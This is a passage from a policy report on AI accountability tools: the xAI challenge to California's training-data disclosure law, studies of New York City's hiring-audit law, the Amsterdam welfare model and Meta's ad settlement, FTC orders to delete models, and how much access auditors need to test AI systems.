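A legislature could make developers pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, which would remove the argument about alternatives. The woman would still have to show that she lost the job because of the tool. To show this, she would need the tool's scores and settings, and probably an expert to test it.

Inspection powers would solve the problem of access, but inspectors would still rely on audits and provenance records. American bank examiners can demand a bank's records without an invitation, and an AI inspector with similar powers would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute has much of the expertise for this job but none of the powers. Yet an inspector who compares a company's claims with its records and runs tests is carrying out an audit. If the developer never recorded which datasets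 it used, even an inspector with legal authority would have no list to obtain.

Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, roughly as American drug regulation does. A drug manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence and can refuse approval. A licence for AI would be close to an impact assessment, but with a regulator able to refuse approval. That answers the complaint that assessments have no consequences, but the company would still produce most of the evidence. The regulator would also need a standard for what is safe enough, and nobody has one for a model that people may use for tasks as different as writing poetry and processing payroll.

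Banning a technology depends least on assessments. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot make such a system legal by assessing it carefully. Selbst agrees that some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need forceful action before assessments can inform it. But few people want to ban every tool that ranks résumés, and regulators still need information to enforce a narrower ban. The EU ban does not cover software that scores only the words a candidate says, so a regulator has to find out which signals a product uses, usually from technical records or an inspection.

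The critics' argument about timing is better. Selbst concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and that a weak law could use it up. He answers that without the information from assessments, legislators would lack some of the knowledge they need and would meet more resistance from industry. Colorado's experience is awkward for both sides, because its legislature repealed the stronger duty of care along with the assessment requirement.

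### Trade secrets and compelled speech

The opposite criticism is that these tools demand too much. The leading example is a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued the state's attorney general three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

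xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to block the law while the case continued. One claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner tries to keep confidential. xAI says this describes the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned of a new source would go and acquire the same data.
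2. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.
3. The owner of a secret mainly owns the power to keep others out, so forced publication destroys the property.
4. California offers no compensation.

xAI adds that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, yet the law covers models released since 2022. This is probably its best point. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that a takings claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and that the law's retroactive reach could therefore help xAI. The point loses force for models that xAI began after the law passed.

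The second claim is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak, and xAI argues that this extends to facts a company would rather not state. It relies on Judge Milan Smith's (2024) ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which favoured the social media company X in its challenge to another Californian law. That law required platforms to report on their content-moderation policies, and the appeals court applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. xAI also suspects California of trying to influence its models' output by exposing data that the state considers biased.

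xAI further claims that the law is too vague to obey, since a "high-level summary" might mean a hundred words or a hundred pages. As for consumers, it argues that they care how well a model works and cannot judge it from a list of datasets, whereas competitors can put such a list to immediate use. It would rather give consumers test results from developers or "outside certifiers". An objection to one accountability tool thus contains an argument for another.

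California replies that the law requires disclosure of facts that help people choose between products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the attorney general called this "classic commercial speech", which American courts give governments more room to regulate than political speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free expression, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

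Another supporter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming material it got from other people as its own secret. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, just as a chef can keep a recipe secret even though anyone can buy the ingredients.

Sokhansanj replies, more practically, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why an equally general summary would give away its secrets. xAI had itself posted a limited disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared the state would find it insufficient.

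### The rulings so far

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win. Relying on generalizations seriously weakens a trade-secret claim, which depends on what a particular company knows and its rivals do not.

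The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's reasoning on speech. He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, so California would have to show that it directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. He was also unpersuaded by xAI's objection that "dataset" is undefined, because xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint.

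In his ruling, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, and said that evidence might show the summaries to be of limited use to consumers. xAI appealed. In May it told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that his decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The company pressed its case again on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law remains in force during the appeal.

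In this case, making a summary vaguer weakens xAI's claim that it reveals a secret, but also weakens California's claim that it helps anyone. Supporters of disclosure have run into the same difficulty, which Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Confidential disclosure to regulators or auditors would answer most of the trade-secret objection, though the public would then have to trust whoever had seen the details. AB 2013 provides for neither confidential disclosure nor the redactions that California's frontier AI law allows.

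The compelled-speech argument could reach much further than AB 2013. Sokhansanj warns that some of xAI's theories, if courts adopted them, would call into question the frontier AI laws in California and New York, and even ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Judges may be reluctant to go that far just to exempt developers from posting information about their data online.

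### Unsettled standards, small firms and differing state laws

Some critics have no constitutional objection but think the duties have come too early. According to Metcalf and colleagues, even what counts as an adequate assessment is contested. A legislature that picks a test now may write a poor one into law for years, and companies will then build their products to pass it. This is a good argument against requiring pass-or-fail certificates, but not against requiring developers to write down what they tested and what they found, since regulators need such records to learn which tests work.

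Costs burden small firms most. Even an audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level could cost more than a start-up that ranks résumés earns in a year, although their estimate is for frontier developers and a bias audit of one hiring tool should be much simpler. AB 2013 applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a covered system, and it has exemptions for security, aircraft and national defence but none for small businesses. California's frontier law spares small firms by setting a revenue threshold for its main duties. But revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small vendor can unfairly reject thousands of applicants.

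xAI also complains about the work of tracking down and summarising information about its older datasets, and says the cost rises with the age of the model. This is partly an argument for provenance records. A developer that had logged its sources as it went along would have much less searching to do.

Differences between state and local rules add to the work. An employer that uses one hiring tool across the country may need a bias audit for New York City, a risk assessment for California and, from 2027, notices and explanations for applicants in Colorado. An employer can obey all three, although critics often describe such rules as conflicting. The main problem is duplication, which a common format or a single federal standard could reduce. A federal law that only removed the state duties would help companies less than they might expect, because their customers would still want some evidence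 that the tool works.

### Four questions of fact

Advocates of the three tools and their critics disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation. They also make different assumptions about four matters that evidence could settle, at least in part:

1. **Do companies carry out these duties, and do they change their systems as a result?** Selbst's prediction about office procedure depends on this, and so does the hope that writing an assessment makes developers think.
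2. **How much must an auditor see to reach a reliable conclusion?** If sending questions to a model is enough, developers can keep most of their secrets. If auditors need its internal workings and the company's records, an audit without them may give false comfort.
3. **Can outsiders check what a developer says about its training data?** Those who put provenance first need some way of catching a false or incomplete statement, and xAI's critics need one if public summaries are to help consumers.
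4. **Does an auditor reach different conclusions when the audited company chooses and pays it?** The more it does, the stronger the case for giving those choices to someone else.

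## Whether assessments and audits are carried out and change anything

Much of the evidence on whether companies carry out required assessments and audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since the city began enforcing it in July 2023, researchers have searched employers' websites for the audits, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement. There is less evidence on whether findings lead to changes, and most of it comes from individual cases, such as a welfare model in Amsterdam and a lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook.

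### What the New York law requires

The law applies when an employer uses software to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, and the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out three main duties for employers:

1. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.
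2. The employer must publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios. It must also say when it began using the tool and how many of the people assessed were of unknown sex or race.
3. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool, and what the tool assesses, ten business days before using it.

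An employer can meet all three duties and keep using a tool that its own audit shows to be biased, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's findings. Other laws still forbid discrimination. Local Law 144 also does not cover software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet candidates. This leaves out people who may never hear about a job because the software overlooked them.

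Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers their tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's test, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

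If an employer's recruiter reads only the fifty résumés that score highest, the law probably covers that employer, because it rejects everyone else at that stage on the score alone. A second employer could buy the same software, show recruiters the score beside each candidate's experience, and conclude that the score counts for no more than the experience does. It would then need no audit. A woman who applied to both employers could be scored by the same model each time but have the law's protection only at the first.

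### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices as a job applicant might. The students spent up to thirty minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

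The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. It might also have sent its notice by email, or posted its documents where the students did not find them. Some of these are breaches and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that showed they had complied, but could not calculate what share of the employers covered by the law had done so.

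The employers' replies suggest that their power to decide whether the law applies to them matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits. The other said it used automated tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York City. That is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether applicants did any better under whatever the company used instead.

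The study has limits. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only about four months after enforcement began. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

A longer search found more audits, but still few. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, although the law may not cover much of that software.

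Some employers also seem to have stopped after one audit. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of them. The other employers may have broken the law, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

Employers have a financial reason to keep an audit private. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit showing a low impact ratio would help the plaintiffs. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions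 and may have stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits contain

If employers publish only flattering audits, few of the published impact ratios should fall below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 did. Gerchick and colleagues, however, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about thirty per report, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. With that many comparisons, some of them for small groups, a few ratios may fall below 0.8 by chance. The second collection is also larger and runs a year later. It shows that many employers did publish unfavourable figures, which weakens the suspicion that they hide all of them, but it provides no information about the audits that employers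 withheld.

Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left applicants whose race or sex was unknown out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex.

- If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%. The ratio falls to 0.53.
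- If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, it selected 90 of 150, or 60%. The ratio rises to 1.2.

On the less favourable assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets employers use data that has little to do with their own hiring. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on an audit of other employers' results, and later it only has to add its own data to the pool. Several employers that used HireVue's software posted reports with some identical figures. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

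When there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data, and the city sets no standard for it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another used test data in which the tool selected every group at exactly the same rate. Neither audit is useful for judging how the tool treats real applicants, but an employer could post either one and describe its software as audited. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

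The city does not collect the reports in one place, and some employers replaced the previous year's report at the same web address. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a tool has become fairer unless they saved the old report.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

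DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools during the period, according to *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), from the local news site Hoodline. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the fullest account of the review, describes one test caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Both writers work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

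DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and to explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer illegally failed to send a notice has no way of knowing that there was a tool or what it was called. This is the main difficulty with complaints, and better telephone routing would not solve it.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these. The auditors found them even though the city had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had published audits, the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. The review did not cover employers that had published nothing,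 where the more serious breaches are likely to be.

This is partly because the city gave the job to an agency that was not equipped for it. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and described an "education-first approach". The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had rarely asked it to.

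Wright and colleagues wrote that the law lets DCWP act only on complaints, but the Comptroller's auditors found that it could look for violations proactively and seldom did. If the auditors are right, the city could have learned much more about the silent employers by asking a sample of them what software they use and how.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the agency had received only two complaints and its complaint system lost most of the test calls. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

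### Developments in 2026

DCWP has changed considerably since then. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In May 2026, he told the council that DCWP had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

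Lawyers for employers expect that to change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new research and analytics division at DCWP and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP has added the staff, though law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend action, though Hoodline notes that the office could not impose penalties itself.

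Other legislators have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to give notice instead of commissioning bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It does let courts consider an employer's bias testing when deciding a discrimination claim. This may give employers a better reason to test than New York's law does, because an employer that tested and fixed its tool can use the records in its defence, whereas publishing a bad result in New York mainly gives evidence to the employer's opponents.

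### The record of government agencies

Governments that require impact assessments of themselves face the same problem of deciding which systems the requirement covers. In Canada, outsiders can at least count the assessments that federal departments have published. The government had published 18 by April 2024, when researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario released a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried.

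Dividing one number by the other gives 6%, but like the New York figures, this is not a compliance rate. Many of the tools in the register did work that Canada's directive does not cover, such as research, and the directive originally exempted systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. In November 2025 the Canadian government published its own register, with more than 400 systems. This is better than anything New York offers, because the public can see that a system exists even when it has no assessment. Someone would still have to decide which of the systems the directive covers to find out how many assessments are missing.

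New York City has not reached that stage even for its own software. It still relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

American federal agencies face a firmer rule. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave them until 3 April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test each system, write an impact assessment for it, monitor it and provide human oversight. They must stop using any system for which they cannot meet the requirements.

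The rule sets a deadline and a duty to stop, which Local Law 144 lacks for biased tools, so it is a useful test of whether such requirements work. However, the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether it is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The Biden administration had set a similar deadline of December 2024 and allowed extensions, but the next administration replaced that rule before many of the extensions had run out. Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI systems but not the assessments, so an inventory entry is weaker evidence than one of Canada's published forms.

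### The welfare model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam went further than any of these laws required, and then gave up its model. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications to check for fraud or mistakes. It hoped to investigate fewer people wrongly and to treat applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later obtained the city's documents and reconstructed what happened.

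The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as past benefits and assets, and left out nationality and sex. The city hired outside consultants to review it and asked for the views of a council that represents welfare recipients, most of whom opposed the whole idea. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some training examples more weight, and the difference shrank.

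In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the existing process did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

The trial mattered more than the written assessments. All the city's earlier work, including the correction for bias, suggested that the model was ready, and only the trial on real applications showed that it wasn't. By then, a council following an ordinary assessment procedure could have already put the model into full use.

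It also helped that the city could compare the model's results with its caseworkers' performance, so nobody could defend the model by pointing out that every system makes mistakes. The politician in charge of welfare could cancel the project without asking a vendor or a court. The city lost half a million euros, but it had not promised investors a product. Dutch politicians also remembered a national scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A private developer would have lost more by stopping and had less reason to fear the consequences of continuing.

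### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta changed its advertising system because the American government sued it. In June 2022 the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook's algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex in deciding which users saw housing advertisements. Even if a landlord asked to reach everyone in a city, Facebook might show the advertisement mostly to white users. Meta settled the same day the department filed the case. It agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and to stop using one of its tools for finding audiences.

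The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the other terms were more demanding. Meta had to build a system to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely match the audience the advertiser had chosen. If women make up 50% of the chosen audience but receive 62% of the views, for example, the gap is roughly 12 percentage points. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views. By the end of that year, the gap should be no more than 10% for 91.7% of these advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

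An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify Meta's figures. It had no power to force Meta to act, but its findings went to people who did. A federal court was to oversee the agreement until June 2026, and the Justice Department could resume its lawsuit against Meta if the new system did not reduce the disparities enough.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues bought advertisements to test the new system and confirmed that it made audiences more balanced. But they found that advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget put a housing advertisement in front of fewer people. The settlement counted views instead of individuals, and it did not stop Meta from closing a gap by showing advertisements to fewer people in the favoured group. The researchers showed that a different method could have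 reduced the gap while reaching more people at a lower cost.

Metcalf and colleagues describe this difficulty with impacts and harms. A precise target made it possible to check what Meta did, and Meta then did what the target measured. A woman looking for a flat cares whether she sees the advertisement, but the percentages in the settlement do not guarantee that more women like her will see it.

### Orders to delete models

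The FTC has used a more drastic remedy, making companies delete algorithms built on data they didn't have proper permission to use. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them. The company had to delete the resulting models and the pictures it had kept after customers closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

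Deleting only the data would have let both companies keep what they had gained from it. The remedy also gives other developers a reason to check their sources before training, because the possible loss grows with the value of the model. A fine does not have this effect if it is small compared with the income from the model.

The FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers after false matches. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms built with them, and not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If it later uses a similar system, it must assess and test the system regularly. It must also shut the system down if it cannot control the risks, which most impact assessment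 laws do not require.

These orders work only if someone knows which models were trained on the data. Everalbum had one app and a few models, but a developer that has mixed data from thousands of sources and then used one model's output to train the next may not know what it would have to delete. All three companies settled, so no court has decided whether the agency could force an unwilling developer to destroy a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

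It is uncertain how often the FTC will use the remedy in future. Commissioners from both parties supported the Everalbum order, and the best-known orders date from 2019 to 2023. The agency has since become more cautious about restricting AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, which makes a writing assistant, because it thought the order unduly burdened innovation. That order concerned the assistant's ability to write fake reviews, not its training data, but a developer might reasonably conclude that the risk of losing a model has fallen.

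### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, someone with the power to stop the system had a result or a duty specific enough to act on. The table compares these cases with the New York law and with the companies that improved their facial analysis products after Gender Shades.

| Case | Who could force a change | What they measured or ordered | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
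| Amsterdam | The city, which owned the model | Wrongful flags by group, compared with caseworkers | The end of the trial | The city dropped the model |
| Meta | The Justice Department and a court | A gap of at most 10% for most housing advertisements | End of 2023 | Meta changed its system |
| Everalbum | The FTC | Deletion of models built with customers' pictures | Set in the order | The company agreed to delete them |
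| Local Law 144 | DCWP, but only over audits and notices | Impact ratios, with no required level | Every year | Few employers published audits |
| Gender Shades | Nobody | Error rates for named products | None | Three companies reduced their errors |

The companies that Gender Shades named improved their systems without being forced to, but they had customers who could go elsewhere. The customer for a hiring model is the employer, not the rejected applicant, and the employer may be satisfied with it. Publicity is therefore likely to work less well for hiring tools, and an audit that few people can find creates hardly any publicity.

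A comparison within DCWP also supports the case for clear rules. The agency sets a minimum pay rate for delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour, and this year it recovered nearly $5 million from three apps that had paid less. In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech on prices and wages set by surveillance, Levine (2026) rejected "more disclosure" as the answer to large differences in power and called for simple rules with vigorous enforcement. DCWP has been far more effective with the law that sets a pay rate than with the hiring law, which only requires employers to publish numbers. But delivery workers can also see what they earned and complain if it is too little, and the hiring law had its worst years under a different commissioner, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the type of law.

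Five or six cases are too few to establish what makes audits and assessments work. They are also not a fair sample, because people write about an audit when something dramatic follows. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a developer quietly corrects a model after an internal assessment or ignores the findings. The public would know much less about the Amsterdam case if the city had refused to release its documents.

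The Meta and FTC cases also began with accusations that a company had broken the law. Guidehouse's checks came after Meta had agreed to change, so they are evidence that an audit can keep a company to a promise, but not that a routine yearly audit would have led Meta to make one. Amsterdam and Gender Shades are the only cases here in which findings alone prompted a change, and the organisation that received the bad news in Amsterdam had no profits at stake.

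Better evidence would not be hard to collect. To learn how many New York employers are breaking the law, DCWP could choose a few hundred at random and require each to show what hiring software it uses. It could then tell half of the offenders that it would return in six months, and compare their tools with those of the rest to see whether the prospect of an inspection makes employers fix their tools.

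## How much access an auditor needs

If DCWP did send inspectors to a few hundred employers, how much access they needed would depend on which claim they wanted to check. They could run test résumés through an employer's software in an afternoon without learning any trade secrets. They would learn more by looking inside the model or reading the developer's records, but they would need help from the developer, who might worry about leaks.

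### What each kind of access can support

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible answer. White-box access lets the auditor train the model further and see everything inside it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it calculates for a particular input). "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as code, training data, documents, internal test results and help from staff.

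The table applies these terms to the hiring model.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Changing the name on these 3,000 résumés did not change the score | No applicant will ever lose out because of a name |
| Grey-box | The model rejected this résumé by a narrow margin | The model ignores the applicant's sex |
| White-box | A short period of retraining did not bring back a bias that the developer had removed | The developer had permission to use the training data |
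| Documents, code and staff | The developer knew before release that career gaps lowered scores | The employer's version behaves as the documents describe |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to what a deployer can see, such as logs, the instructions given to the model and the tools the model used. An employer investigating an unfair rejection could have all of these without being able to see inside the model. A regulator called in after an incident typically has only black-box access, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more.

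Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced only three of them without the developer's involvement, all on open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But an auditor cannot tell from the weights what data the developer used or why it made its choices.

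### The argument against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests have several weaknesses. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, which matters if someone later runs the model without the filter.

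A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way. Asking a language model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model produced the answer. If the hiring model's explanation for rejecting a woman was lack of experience, an auditor could not assume that was the real reason.

With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake, instead of trying changes at random. This works very well for image systems but is harder for text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's colour can.

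White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box testing can only produce examples of the chatbot pandering or not pandering. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple program to predict from the chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

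The same method could test whether the hiring model encodes an applicant's sex. If it does not, the score is very unlikely to depend on sex. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the model might encode an applicant's sex without its affecting the score. A negative result might mean only that the auditor's program was too simple to find the information.

Auditors can also use the developer's documents and data. Internal test results show what the developer has already tested, so auditors can concentrate on the gaps. Training records may let them trace a fault to a particular dataset, and notes of past decisions may show whether the developer took a known problem seriously.

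The case for white-box access was weaker for language models in 2024 than the paper's title suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and that prompts written by people were among the most effective ways to make language models misbehave. Researchers had developed several of the best automated attacks on closed models by using open models. An auditor could therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access without seeing inside the closed model. The case for access to documents and data doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can reconstruct a company's internal test results from another company's model.

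### What outsiders have found without permission

People who think black-box access is often enough can point to two studies whose researchers did not see inside the systems they tested. Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs to commercial software and found large differences in error rates. Imana and colleagues bought advertisements and found out how Meta's changes affected housing advertisers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system, and an auditor can use the same test whatever method the developer used to build it. Auditors can also easily query an AI system as often as they like, for example with hundreds of versions of the same résumé, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition. The argument does not settle when auditors need more access.

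Companies have used a similar argument to limit auditors' access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated. It is reasonable to want black-box tests in every audit, but a company that wants audits limited to them has an obvious conflict of interest.

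The two sides are mostly concerned with different kinds of failure. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of about one in five darker-skinned women, an error common enough to show up in a few dozen tests. Casper and colleagues worry more about failures that are very rare or that appear only when someone looks for them.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses, which would still allow a million failures in a billion uses.

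The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show this. For any large number of tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The table shows how quickly the number of tests needed grows as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Failures in a billion uses |
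|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 200 million |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1,000 |

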